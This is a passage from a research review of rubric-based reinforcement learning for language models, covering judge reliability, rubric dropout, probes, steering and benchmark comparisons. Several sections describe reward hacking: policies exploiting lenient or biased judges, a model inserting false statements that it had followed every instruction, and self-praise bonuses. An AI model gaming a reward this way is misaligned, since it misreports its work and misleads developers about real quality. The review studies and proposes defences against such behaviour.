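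The instructions for the rubric-free comparison put long answers at a disadvantage. Judges were to score a response that listed many items with several errors below a shorter, accurate one. The scale for factual correctness also counted false claims without adjusting for length. A response with one error in ten claims falls in the band for a rating of 5, while one with three errors in thirty claims falls in the band for a 3, despite having the same error rate. Within a prompt, the share of false claims had almost no correlation with how many "include" criteria the response met, so much of the fall in this rating could come from length. Even so, a patient may be worse off with three false claims than with one.

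The effect was weaker on HealthBench prompts, where the trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24. When both sets of judges had a clear favourite, the judges without a rubric chose the base model about 57% of the time. Mahmoud and colleagues connect the weaker effect to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, in which 22.5% of the weight is for avoiding things. But judges without a rubric never see that balance, and a more likely reason is that the model's responses grew less on these prompts, by a factor of 1.7 instead of 2.8.

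These findings matter most for the claim that quality standards transfer. The details in the trained CoreCraft model's emails, such as a delivery window, are all items that a rubric could list. A judge using a similar rubric would score the emails higher on a new test even if customers found them tiresome. To show that quality standards had transferred, Surge AI would need evidence that readers prefer the new emails without consulting a rubric.

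The findings also bear on constraint tracking, because criteria that forbid something are constraints. The trained model met 53.0% of these criteria, down from 59.4% before training. Surge AI's rubrics may be better balanced, since its examples include a ban on alliteration and a rule about who may not prepare pork. The public ComplexConstraints benchmark has 1,559 criteria, which an outsider could sort into the same categories.

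Mahmoud and colleagues trained each version only once and used language models for all the comparisons with the base model. They also didn't train a version with more criteria about what to avoid, so the link between unbalanced rubrics and worse responses remains a correlation.

### A second judge on unfamiliar prompts

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubric Dropout* that using new prompts in a transfer test is not enough to guard against reward hacking. They trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical or science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the models on outside benchmarks, using HealthBench-Hard (a difficult part of HealthBench) for medicine and 368 ResearchQA prompts for science. Both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the responses.

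Both scores rose at first. In the medical run with the 8-billion-parameter model, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell to about 28%, while GPT-4o-mini's score climbed to 72%. In science, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%, at which point GPT-4o-mini was still crediting 89.5% of the criteria.

Strictness alone would lower the second judge's scores throughout, but it wouldn't make them fall while the other judge's rose. The late responses also looked worse. They were largely repeated headings and placeholder lists, and in science every one hit the length limit.

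Someone who saw only GPT-4o-mini's scores would have concluded that the skills were transferring better and better to new prompts and rubrics that other people wrote. But the early rise is evidence of transfer, because it held up with a judge from a different developer. The science model peaked after roughly 13,000 prompts, whereas the CoreCraft model trained on 1,000 tasks once, so Surge AI may well have stopped training before any such decline.

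Yang and colleagues propose a remedy called rubric dropout. At each training step, the method leaves a random part of the rubric out of the reward, using the same remaining criteria for all rollouts of a prompt. A trick that satisfies one particular criterion then earns reward only some of the time. If the method drops each criterion with probability *f*, a response's lead over its group, before GRPO's division by the standard deviation, has the mean and variance

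$$\mathbb{E}[u] = (1-f)\,u_{\text{full}}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[u] = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

where $u_{\text{full}}$ is the lead on the whole rubric and δ is the response's lead on one criterion. Suppose two responses each lead by 1 point, one through a single criterion and the other through ten criteria worth 0.1 each. With half of the criteria dropped, both leads average 0.5. The variance is 0.25 for the first and only 0.025 for the second, so training receives a steadier signal for broad improvement.

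By the same reasoning, dropout would do little to discourage a confident tone that makes the judge slightly more generous on every criterion, because the effect looks like broad improvement. Yang and colleagues treat the mathematics as motivation, not as an established explanation.

Dropping about half of the criteria raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from the stronger judge late in training by 2.0 points in medicine and 7.0 points in science. The peak scores hardly changed, so dropout's main effect was to prevent the later decline. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have worked about as well, but finding the peak requires the stronger judge. Dropping similarly worded criteria as a group added another 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science.

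Only the science gain is clearly larger than the variation between runs. The researchers repeated one dropout setting, for the 4-billion-parameter medical model, and the two runs scored 26.2% and 23.1%. The run without dropout scored 23.2%. Their main results use the higher dropout score and show a gain of 3 points, which disappears with the other run.

### Judges with a known bias

A natural judge has many biases at once, which makes it hard to say what a policy has exploited. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHERRL, a training environment in which the researchers choose the bias. One judge scores the response against its rubric. A second check adds 0.5 to the reward if the response has a chosen feature, such as particular words, a set format, well-wishing phrases or self-praise.

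The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each of the four biases, once on instruction-following prompts and once on health questions. The model learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs. The researchers suggest that in the other two, the rewarded feature was so rare in ordinary responses that the model seldom received the bonus for it.

The table shows how the instruction-following models did on IFBench, where a program checks whether responses follow the rules, and on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of responses.

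| Training | IFBench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 10.3 |
| Judge without an added bias | 33.3 | 8.5 |
| Bias towards particular words | 27.3 | 9.5 |
| Bias towards self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 |
| Bias towards a format | 27.3 | 7.0 |

The model that learned to praise itself scored 9.6 points lower on IFBench than the model with the unbiased reward, a difference of about 2.6 standard errors. It scored 2 points higher on Arena-Hard. That gain may be noise, but Arena-Hard alone would not have shown that the model had become worse at following instructions. Wang and colleagues suggest that the features the model exploited also raised its scores from Arena-Hard's judge.

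The bonus was unusually large, since a rubric score above 0.5 already counted as completing the task. The experiments therefore show what a policy can do with a biased judge, but provide little evidence of how often natural biases have such effects.

How soon a model began to exploit a judge's bias depended on how the favored feature correlated with success. On the health questions, well-wishing phrases were about as common in successful responses as in unsuccessful ones, and the model began exploiting them at step 68. Self-praise was more common in unsuccessful responses, and exploitation began at step 460. If this pattern holds for natural judges, a model will first pick up features that are common in good answers, such as tidy structure, which are the hardest to distinguish from real improvement.

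### Extra criteria in Meta's method

*Rubric-Based Benchmarking and Reinforcement Learning for Advancing LLM Instruction Following* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes reward hacking that Meta encountered while developing RIFL. The model began to add statements that it had followed every instruction, which misled the judge. The researchers responded by training a better judge and adding two criteria to every rubric, one requiring a clean response without features such as long self-evaluations and the other requiring a complete response.

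Fine-tuning on experts' verdicts raised the judge's F1 agreement with experts from 0.515 to 0.728, where 1 is perfect. This is about the same as the 0.723 scored by o3-mini, the model that grades AdvancedIF. The researchers say the two added criteria stopped the artificial statements and overlong responses, which returned without them. They give an example but no counts.

RIFL's all-or-nothing reward made the added criteria especially effective, because failing either one reduced the reward to zero. Under partial credit, adding two criteria to a typical ComplexConstraints rubric of 19 would make 21, and failing one would lower the reward by less than 5% of the maximum. A statement that failed one added criterion but misled the judge on two others would still increase the reward. Surge AI's reward formula allows for separate penalties, which could be larger, but its instruction-following run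 didn't use them.

### Which transfer results depend on a judge

The table groups the main transfer results by how each test was graded. It does not cover the other explanations, such as better recall or more thorough work.

| How the test was graded | Main results | Could pleasing the judge explain the gain? |
|---|---|---|
| A language model with a rubric or a written question | ComplexConstraints and CoreCraft held-out tasks; AdvancedIF; MultiChallenge; HealthBench; MCP Atlas; law and moral dilemmas in *QUBRIC* | Yes, in whole or in part |
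| A program comparing answers or checking rules | GPQA and MATH (Bhattarai and colleagues); MuSR (*QUBRIC*); IFEval (Peng and colleagues) | No |
| A program checking the final state of files or applications | Toolathlon after CoreCraft training; held-out office tasks and Toolathlon after office-task training | No |
| The benchmark's official protocol, which Mehta and colleagues don't describe | BFCL and τ²-Bench after CoreCraft training | Unclear |

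Pleasing a judge also can't explain any result of the office-task run, including its gain on SWE-Bench Pro, because programs supplied the reward.

The three parts of Surge AI's claim depend on judges to different degrees. Surge AI's evidence for workflow decomposition includes Toolathlon, where a persuasive final message earns no credit. Its evidence that constraint tracking carries over to conversations comes entirely from two judged tests, AdvancedIF and MultiChallenge. Its evidence for quality standards consists of judged scores and selected examples.

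Some judged tests are also easier than others to pass by pleasing the judge. On MultiChallenge, the judge answers one narrow question about each reply, so confident prose shouldn't change its answer much. The large gain on remembering early instructions is therefore better evidence that the model learned the task than the gain on the held-out prompts, which the training judge graded. Peng and colleagues also found a gain on IFEval, which is separate evidence of improved constraint tracking.

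### Surge AI's reply

Mehta and colleagues agree that models learn to exploit noise in a reward during training. They describe three safeguards: calibrating the criteria, using a judge model separate from the policy, and inspecting sample responses from before and after training.

Rubric writers calibrate the judge by editing a response and checking that the verdict changes with it. This is more careful than most calibration, but they make those edits before training starts. A policy then produces thousands of responses and learns from whichever ones earn credit, so it can find weaknesses that the writers didn't think to test. Calibration also checks only whether the judge applies a criterion correctly, so it can't reveal what the rubric leaves out.

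Using a separate judge prevents a policy from exploiting preferences it would share with a copy of itself. That didn't prevent reward hacking in the Scale AI experiments, where a Qwen policy exploited a judge from OpenAI. Surge AI's training judge, GPT-5-mini, is much better than GPT-4o-mini. Mahmoud and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini agreed with their panel on 91% of criteria in medicine and 90% in science. Most of its errors were in the policy's favor, though, since it wrongly credited about 8% of all criteria and wrongly rejected about 1%.

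With a judge of about this quality, false credit probably explains only part of the ComplexConstraints gain. In Scale AI's strong-judge runs, the panel rejected 15% to 28% of new credits. If the same share of Surge AI's 15.5-point held-out gain was false, 11 to 13 points would remain. This estimate is rough because the exploitation rate covers new credits between checks, not the net gain, and Surge AI's calibrated criteria may be easier to judge.

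Mehta and colleagues compared samples of early and late responses and found no systematic loss of quality. This is a sound approach. In the CHERRL experiments, automated monitors that examined each training step separately missed three of the six cases of exploitation, while an agent that compared responses across training found all six. But Mehta and colleagues don't report how many responses they read, who read them, or whether the readers knew which version of the model wrote each one.

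Two further tests would address most of these doubts without new training. In the first, judge models from several developers would regrade the held-out responses. Three judges grading two versions of the model on about 2,000 criteria would give about 12,000 verdicts, fewer than the training judge gave in grading one rollout for each of the 900 training prompts. In the second, people who haven't seen the rubrics would choose between the two versions' responses without knowing which is which. If they preferred the trained model about as often as the rubric scores imply, neither a lenient judge nor an incomplete rubric could explain much of the gain.

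## Evidence from inside the models

Better grading can show that a model's responses improved, but not what changed inside the model. Mehta and colleagues hypothesise that keeping track of many requirements is a single skill. If they are right, a model might use some of the same internal signals when it follows a word limit, leaves out a banned ingredient or applies a rule from eight turns earlier. Researchers have looked for such shared signals, but mostly in models not trained with rubric-based reinforcement learning.

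### Probes and steering

As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these numbers, leaving the language model itself unchanged. With activations *h*, learned weights *w* and a constant *b*, the probe's estimate that the answer to some question is yes is

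$$P(\text{yes}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a probe that separates true statements from false ones. It works best on activations from the middle layers of small models such as Llama-3-8B, so those models already represent whether a statement is true partway through their processing.

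A probe's accuracy can be less impressive than it looks. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of conflicting instructions, points out that a model that produces two different outcomes must encode the difference somewhere. The study's best probe scored 0.97, but surface features alone were enough to score about 0.80. Testing a probe on kinds of instruction it wasn't trained on is more informative.

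Probes find correlations. To test whether a signal affects what the model writes, researchers use activation steering, which changes the activations while the model is running. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, gave models pairs of prompts that differed only in one instruction, such as a request for facts about Lionel Messi with and without a requirement to use the data format JSON. With *N* pairs, the steering vector is the average difference in activations at the end of the prompt:

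$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(x_i^{+} - x_i\right)$$

where $x_i^{+}$ comes from the prompt with the instruction and $x_i$ from the prompt without it. Averaging over many requests removes most of what is specific to Messi and keeps what is specific to JSON. The researchers then rescaled the vector and added it to the model's activations on new prompts.

### New tasks and new kinds of instruction

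In *Do LLMs “Know” Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict whether a model would follow an instruction. They scored the probes by AUROC, a ranking measure that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. On new tasks with familiar types of instruction, the probes scored between 0.74 and 0.88. On new types of instruction, they scored between 0.50 and 0.56, little better than guessing. Using 25 types of instruction didn't change this result.

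A probe trained to predict whether the model will avoid a banned word in a recipe may therefore work for banned words in a speech, but not for word limits. This is evidence against a single linear signal that predicts whether the model will follow instructions of any kind. It doesn't rule out a shared process that a linear probe can't detect.

Heo and colleagues also found that moving the model's activations in the direction associated with success made it follow instructions more often than random changes did. The direction was more closely related to the prompt's phrasing than to the difficulty of the task or the instruction. This fits the elicitation explanation, since a model that fails under one wording and succeeds under another already has the ability.

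Steering experiments give similar results. Stolfo and colleagues computed a separate vector for each formatting rule and tested them on four models with up to 9 billion parameters. Without a written instruction, the models happened to satisfy the rules about 10% of the time, and steering raised this to about 30%. When the prompt included the instruction, steering noticeably helped two of the four models.

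The vectors mostly encoded the content of particular rules. The JSON vector favoured tokens such as opening brackets, and the German vector favoured German words. A vector for "do not use this word" made the model more likely to use the word, so the researchers had to subtract a vector for including it instead. Steering also did little for a rule that required a particular closing sentence, probably because the sentence differed between prompts and averaging removed it. Many ComplexConstraints requirements also depend on the prompt, such as the rule about who may not prepare pork.

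One vector, computed from general requests to be brief, also helped Phi-3 keep to limits of one to five sentences, so a model can evidently reuse one signal for several similar constraints. Steering for two constraints at once, such as a format and a length, improved adherence to both. But the researchers added the two vectors at different layers, because earlier work had largely failed to combine several vectors into one.

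This method shows that models without instruction tuning can already act on some instruction vectors. Vectors from instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 improved the untuned versions, and for the 2-billion-parameter model they worked better than vectors from the untuned model itself. For formatting rules, tuning may therefore work partly by giving the model a clearer signal to use an ability it already has. Because the method gives each instruction its own vector, its success doesn't show whether the vectors have anything in common.

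### Testing for one shared mechanism

*How LLMs Follow Instructions* (Rocchetti and Ferrara, 2026) is the most direct recent test of whether instruction-following tasks share one mechanism. It covered nine tasks in three models. Probes trained on one task transferred weakly to others, and mainly to tasks that required similar skills. The researchers also removed information from the models to see which tasks suffered. They found only a few dependencies between tasks, whereas damage to a single shared mechanism should have harmed all nine. The dependencies were often one-way, meaning task A could depend on something that task B uses without the reverse being true.

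Rocchetti and Ferrara conclude that models follow instructions by coordinating many language skills rather than applying one general process for checking constraints. Signals for structural constraints appeared in earlier layers than those for tasks about meaning. The models also seemed to monitor constraints while writing rather than plan the whole response beforehand.

This counts against the strongest reading of Surge AI's claim, that rubric training improves a single ability to track constraints. It is compatible with a weaker reading, because coordination could also improve with practice, as it did in some of the experiments on combining skills.

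The mechanism could also be partly shared because a model has to give an instruction enough weight before it can follow it, even though it may use different skills to count words and to avoid pork. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) describes SpotLight, a method that keeps a set proportion of the model's attention on the instructions while the model writes. SpotLight improves adherence without a separate vector for each rule. Rubric training could have a similar effect, which would help explain why the ComplexConstraints model improved so much at remembering early instructions and following system prompts. But too much emphasis on instructions can lower the quality of the text, as in the flower-shop response.

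*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* is stronger evidence for transfer between formats than for transfer between skills. It compares two styles of prompt, one of them a direct instruction, and finds that a model uses some of the same internal representations of a task for both. Performance varies with how strongly a prompt activates the components that carry these representations. Some failures occur because another task's representation competes with the right one. Similar competition may explain why the untrained model broke the three-sentence limit in its camera guide, but no one has checked the model's activations.

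These findings may also apply less well to models that reason in writing. Stolfo and colleagues steered Phi-3, Gemma 2 and Mistral models, which answer without a separate reasoning stage. Qwen3-4B (Thinking) can list the requirements before it answers and check them one by one. That procedure would be the same for a word limit and a dietary rule, even if the model used different activations for each check. A probe applied only to the prompt would not detect this shared procedure.

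### Recognising a satisfied criterion

Probes can also test whether a model's activations show that a response it did not write meets a criterion. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-1.7B a question, a response and one criterion, then trained a linear probe on its activations to predict GPT-4o's verdict.

The small model's activations contained much more information than its written verdicts. On science rubrics, the probe achieved a macro-F1 of 0.835, compared with 0.443 for the written verdicts. The probe also worked on responses from two models outside its training data, though its score fell to 0.741.

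To test transfer between subjects, the researchers trained probes on 350 questions from one subject, used 50 more to choose the settings, and tested on 100 questions from each subject.

| Probe trained on | Macro-F1 on science | Macro-F1 on medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Science rubrics | 0.754 | 0.718 |
| Medical rubrics | 0.702 | 0.782 |

The science probe, trained without any medical labels, scored 0.718 on medicine, compared with 0.782 for the probe trained on medicine and about 0.5 for guessing. It therefore achieved roughly three quarters of the medicine probe's advantage over guessing. Part of the signal for "this response meets this criterion" seems to be common to both subjects.

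Although the subject changed, both sets of rubrics come from the collections that Gunjal and colleagues built, and GPT-4o supplied the labels for both. The probe may therefore have learned a shared rubric style or GPT-4o's leniency along with the content. Xie and colleagues caution that the results don't imply rubric judgement that works equally well in every domain.

More importantly, the probe measures recognition of a satisfied criterion in a finished response, not the ability to write one. A person can often tell that a timetable has no clashes without being able to construct it. In the same study, better recognition didn't reliably produce better policies. The 8-billion-parameter probe agreed with GPT-4o more closely than the 1.7-billion-parameter probe did, but the policy trained with it as judge scored 0.506, compared with 0.643 for the policy trained with the smaller one. In a sample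 of eight groups of rollouts, the larger probe gave every response a reward above 0.95, which left GRPO almost nothing to learn from. (The policy trained with the smaller probe also gained 5.3 points on GPQA Diamond, about 1.1 standard errors.)

Xie and colleagues also trained the judge models on GPT-4o's rubric verdicts and compared probes before and after. On science rubrics, this training raised the score of the 1.7-billion-parameter model's written verdicts from 0.443 to 0.708, while the probe's score fell slightly, from 0.835 to 0.828. Across four model sizes and two datasets, the training never raised a probe's score by more than 0.02. The models seem to have learned to express judgements that their activations already contained. This is a clear case of elicitation, but it involved supervised training of a judge, not reinforcement learning of a policy.

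### The self-internalization gap

Mahmoud and colleagues' self-internalization gap is a closer measure of what a policy learns from rubrics. It is how much less likely the policy is to produce its rubric-guided answers when the rubric isn't in the prompt. If training has taught the model to do what rubrics require, its ordinary answers should resemble the rubric-guided ones, and the gap should be small.

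The researchers put the rubric in the policy's system prompt and sampled ten answers to each of 300 test prompts. They then had the same policy compute the probability of each answer twice, with the rubric and without it. The gap is the average log-probability per token without the rubric minus the average with it:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{nK}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\left[\ell^{\text{prompt}}(o_{ij}) - \ell^{\text{cond}}(o_{ij})\right]$$

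Here *n* is the number of prompts, *K* the number of answers per prompt and $o_{ij}$ the *j*th answer to prompt *i*. The two ℓ terms are log-probabilities per token, the first with the prompt alone and the second with the rubric as well. If the averages are −1.2 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, the gap is −0.3, and each token is typically about 1.35 times as likely with the rubric as without it. A gap near zero means the rubric hardly changes what the policy would write.

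During each of the four main training runs, the gap correlated with the reward from the panel of stronger judges at between 0.91 and 0.97. Any two measures that rise steadily during training will correlate, so the turning points are more convincing evidence. With the weak training judge, the gap came closest to zero partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward, and then levelled off or widened. A developer can therefore use the gap, unlike the training judge's score, to help decide when to stop training without paying for a panel.

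The researchers ruled out two simpler explanations for why the gap closed. The rubric-guided answers had not become worse and therefore easier to match, since the panel's scores for them stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science. Longer answers did not explain the change either, because answers lengthened most in the runs with the weak judge, where the gap stopped closing.

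The first of these checks also supports elicitation. The untrained policy scored 0.75 on medical prompts when it could see the rubric. Without the rubric, its score never rose above 0.38 during training with the weak judge. The policy could therefore already meet most of the criteria when told what they were. Seeing the rubric also gave it knowledge, because some criteria contain facts that the answer needs. Even so, much of what the policy had to learn from this training was which points a rubric would reward.

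That makes the gap more relevant to quality standards than to constraint tracking. Many ComplexConstraints prompts already state their requirements, so showing the policy the same requirements again in a rubric may change little. The gap could then be small even for a model that often breaks those requirements.

The gap also doesn't show whether a policy has learned a general skill or a habit fitted to one collection of rubrics. A policy that learns to add the disclaimers and headings its training rubrics reward will close the gap on test prompts from the same collection. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end, yet judges without a rubric preferred the base model's answers. To test for a general skill, researchers could train a policy on medical rubrics and measure the gap on legal or business writing, with rubrics by unrelated authors. Even then, the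 gap would measure the policy's output probabilities without showing how the policy produced them.

### What a before-and-after study would measure

None of these studies compares a policy's activations before and after rubric-based reinforcement learning. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) studies models that control robots, but researchers could adapt its design. It compares a model that doesn't follow instructions with a version that does, using 256 scenes. Each scene has several objects and a separate instruction for each one. The image is pixel-identical across a scene's instructions, so any difference in a model's activations must come from the instruction.

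Researchers could give a model the same prompts before and after rubric training, in versions that differ by one constraint. They would train probes on each model to predict whether it will meet that constraint, then test the probes on new types of constraint. If the trained model had acquired a shared signal for tracking constraints, its probes should do better on the new types than the near-chance results that Heo and colleagues found. If it had only learned separate habits, its probes might improve on familiar constraints and still fail on new ones. The researchers would need to probe the model while it reasons and writes, as well as at the end of the prompt.

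The researchers could then use steering to test whether the change matters. They would average the difference between the two models' activations on the same prompts, add it to the untrained model's activations, and check the answers with a program. If this recovered most of the gain on unfamiliar constraints, elicitation would be the most likely explanation. If it helped only with constraints from the training set, the change would look more like a collection of habits.

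Any further training alters a model's activations, so the study would also need a control model trained on the same prompts with random rewards or simple formatting rules. Only a difference between the control model and the rubric-trained one would be evidence about rubrics.

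## What leading models' scores and laboratories' training choices suggest

Studying a model's activations requires access to its weights, which the developers of most leading models keep private. But the models' benchmark scores are public and allow a rougher test. If constraint tracking were one general skill, models that handle many requirements well in a single prompt would also tend to do so when they use tools.

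### Six models on two benchmarks

Surge AI has published task pass rates for leading models on both of its benchmarks. Six models appear in both the ComplexConstraints results from June 2026 and the CoreCraft results from February.

| Model | ComplexConstraints | CoreCraft | Rank on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.4% | 27.2% | 1 and 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.7% | 8.7% | 2 and 5 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 16.0% | 11.3% | 3 and 3 |
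| DeepSeek v3.2 | 1.8% | 24.1% | 4 and 2 |
| Mistral Large | 0.4% | 3.6% | 5 and 6 |
| Nova 2 Pro | 0.0% | 8.9% | 6 and 4 |

A rank correlation is 1 when two lists have the same order, −1 when one reverses the other, and around 0 when the orders are unrelated. With *d* as the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* as the number of models, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 18}{6 \times 35} \approx 0.49$$

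The correlation looks like moderate support for a shared skill, but six models are too few to tell. Shuffling one of the lists at random gives a correlation at least this high about 18% of the time. Nova 2 Pro beat Kimi K2.5 on CoreCraft by only 0.2 points, and if their order were reversed, the correlation would be 0.71.

The two lists may also describe different set-ups. Surge AI ran DeepSeek v3.2 on CoreCraft in its thinking mode and Nova 2 Pro at high reasoning effort, but the ComplexConstraints list gives no settings. Settings can matter a good deal, since Claude Opus 4.6 scored 22.1%, 26.2% or 30.8% on CoreCraft depending on how much it reasoned. DeepSeek's drop from 24.1% to 1.8% might therefore have little to do with constraints. (Leaving DeepSeek out barely changes the correlation, which becomes 0.50.)

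### Larger comparisons

In late November 2026, the best scores were 73.7% on ComplexConstraints and 80.5% on CoreCraft, according to Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page, which also carries the company's other leaderboards. The page shows only the top six models on each benchmark, and only Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Carbon appear in both lists. A list from ten days earlier adds a third model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, but three models are too few to improve on the six-model comparison.

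These scores are also hard to compare with the earlier ones. On Chartography, Surge AI's test of reading charts, GPT 6 Astra scored 71.0% on 18 November and 88.6% on 28 November. Surge AI evidently changed the tasks, the scoring or the set-up, and it may have done the same with CoreCraft.

Other Surge AI leaderboards include enough models for better comparisons. In Antidote, professionals such as doctors and engineers check models' answers to everyday requests, and each model gets an Elo rating, a score based on head-to-head comparisons. Seventeen of the 18 models on the June ComplexConstraints list have an Antidote rating, and the rank correlation between the two leaderboards is 0.95. For the 12 models that also have a rating from professional writers on Hemingway-bench, the correlation between ComplexConstraints and writing is 0.90.

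People do the rating on both tests, so a shared taste among judge models can't explain these correlations, but general ability can. The 17 models range from Ernie 4.5, which passed no ComplexConstraints tasks, to Gemini 3.1 Pro, and a much stronger model tends to do better at nearly everything. If two tests each correlate at 0.95 with general ability and have nothing else in common, they will correlate at about 0.90 with each other. To establish that constraint tracking is a separate skill, researchers would need to show that ComplexConstraints predicts scores on other constraint-heavy tests better than general ability does.

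Comparing models of similar strength removes some of that effect. Nine recent models have published scores on ComplexConstraints and on four agent benchmarks from Surge AI, made up of long tasks in finance, law, healthcare and software.

| Model | ComplexConstraints | Finance | Law | Healthcare | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 73.7% | 38.5% | 9.7% | 24.0% | 31.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 72.9% | 50.5% | 26.2% | 47.2% | 38.3% |
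| Gemini 4 Carbon | 70.9% | 23.8% | 13.8% | 35.2% | 30.6% |
| GPT 6 Astra | 70.8% | 37.3% | 36.6% | 28.4% | 31.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 70.3% | 30.5% | 5.9% | 23.6% | 16.1% |
| GPT 6.1 Sol | 70.1% | 33.5% | 31.6% | 25.2% | 33.9% |
| Muse Wonder | 67.9% | 38.8% | 20.6% | 31.2% | 16.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 67.2% | 40.5% | 26.8% | 34.0% | 50.6% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 64.8% | 27.0% | 11.8% | 22.0% | 12.8% |
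| **Rank correlation with ComplexConstraints** | | 0.13 | −0.13 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

The correlations drop to nearly zero, but this is weak evidence against a shared skill. The nine ComplexConstraints scores span only 9 points, and each has a standard error of about 5 points if the benchmark still has 75 prompts. Their order is mostly noise, so even a real correlation would be hard to detect.

The differences in law are too large to dismiss that way. GPT 6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon have almost the same ComplexConstraints score, but GPT 6.1 Sol passes 31.6% of the legal tasks and Argon passes 5.9%. ComplexConstraints doesn't measure whatever causes this gap, which could be legal knowledge or the ability to work out what a client needs without being told.

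Model rankings also sometimes differ between agent benchmarks. Across 36 models, scores on Surge AI's spreadsheet benchmark, GDP.xlsx, have a rank correlation of 0.88 with scores in finance. Across 24 models, the correlation between spreadsheets and law is only 0.56. Four Gemini models lead on spreadsheets, while four OpenAI models lead in law. If these scores depended mostly on one skill at following complicated instructions, the same developer's models should lead on both.

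### The gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5

On the June list, GPT-5.4 passed 4.9% of ComplexConstraints tasks and GPT-5.5 passed 38.7%. OpenAI released them about seven weeks apart, in March and April 2026. With 75 prompts, the 34-point gap is more than five standard errors, so chance does not plausibly explain it.

Part of the gap comes from the way the benchmark counts success. It has about 21 criteria per prompt, and if a model meets each one independently, these pass rates correspond to meeting

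$$0.049^{1/21} \approx 0.87 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.387^{1/21} \approx 0.96$$

of the criteria. An eightfold rise in tasks passed therefore takes only about nine more points per criterion. But that still removes around two thirds of the failures, compared with the 37% that Surge AI's own training removed on its held-out prompts.

General progress probably explains only a little of this. GPT-5.4 was already a strong model. 

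*GPT-5.4's Higher Performance, Higher Price* reports that GPT-5.4 set records on GDPval, a test of professional work, and on the telecoms part of τ²-Bench. VentureBeat reported that GPT-5.4 solved 56% of tasks on DeepSWE, a coding test that GPT-5.5 led, so GPT-5.5 must have solved fewer than twice as many.

The writers' ratings on Hemingway-bench also suggest that GPT-5.4's score is unusually low. GPT-5.4 is rated 985, about the same as Kimi K2.5 (988) and Qwen 3.5 Plus (990), which passed 18.7% and 16.0% of ComplexConstraints tasks. GPT-5.5 is a modest improvement at 1035. On the usual Elo scale, a 50-point lead means winning about 57% of comparisons.

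Reasoning settings could explain much of the gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. If Surge AI ran GPT-5.4 with little or no reasoning and GPT-5.5 with more, only GPT-5.5 would have had a chance to check its draft against the requirements. Like GPT-5.4, DeepSeek v3.2 did well elsewhere but scored near zero on ComplexConstraints. The 75 prompts are public, so anyone willing to pay for the responses and the judging could test this explanation by running GPT-5.4 at several reasoning settings.

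OpenAI may also have trained GPT-5.5 for this kind of work. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a model that understands tasks earlier, checks its work and keeps going until it has finished. Those habits would help with dense prompts, whether the model learned them from similar prompts or from very different tasks.

Training aimed at such prompts should raise ComplexConstraints scores more than scores on other tests. There is some evidence of this in the Antidote comparison, where GPT-5.5 has the largest mismatch of the 17 models, ranking second on ComplexConstraints but seventh on Antidote. Qwen3.7 Max, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro took the top three places on NC-Bench's *Rule Following*, a separate test of constraints. All three were in the top four on ComplexConstraints in June, but GPT-5.5, the other model in that top four, was not in NC-Bench's top eight. This evidence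 is weak because the top seven models on ComplexConstraints were within 7 points of each other and NC-Bench has only 12 scenarios.

### Training in many environments

Developers now train a single model in many environments. Nvidia, for example, used 21 verifiers (automatic graders) and 37 datasets for Nemotron 3 Super. These counts show that Nvidia valued breadth, but not what it believed about transfer. A developer might add environments because it thinks variety teaches general skills, or because it thinks each environment teaches only the skills it targets.

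An ablation could separate transfer from direct practice. The developer would train one copy of the model in 20 of the 21 environments, then test it on tasks from the one left out. Repeating this for each environment would show which skills arise without direct practice. Training a second set of copies in fewer environments, but on the same total number of rollouts, would show whether variety helps beyond the extra practice.

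Without such experiments, it is hard to tell whether breadth caused an improvement, because laboratories change several things at once. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, attribute major recent gains to laboratories using more computing power for reinforcement learning. A model that trains for longer in more environments could improve because of the longer training or the additional environments.

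Even the companies that build environments don't always know how laboratories use them. One founder told Epoch AI, a research institute, that it would be "pretty hard to answer" how much customers use them for reinforcement learning versus producing solutions for models to imitate. A laboratory's purchase of environments is therefore poor evidence about what rubric rewards teach.

### Buying data one skill at a time

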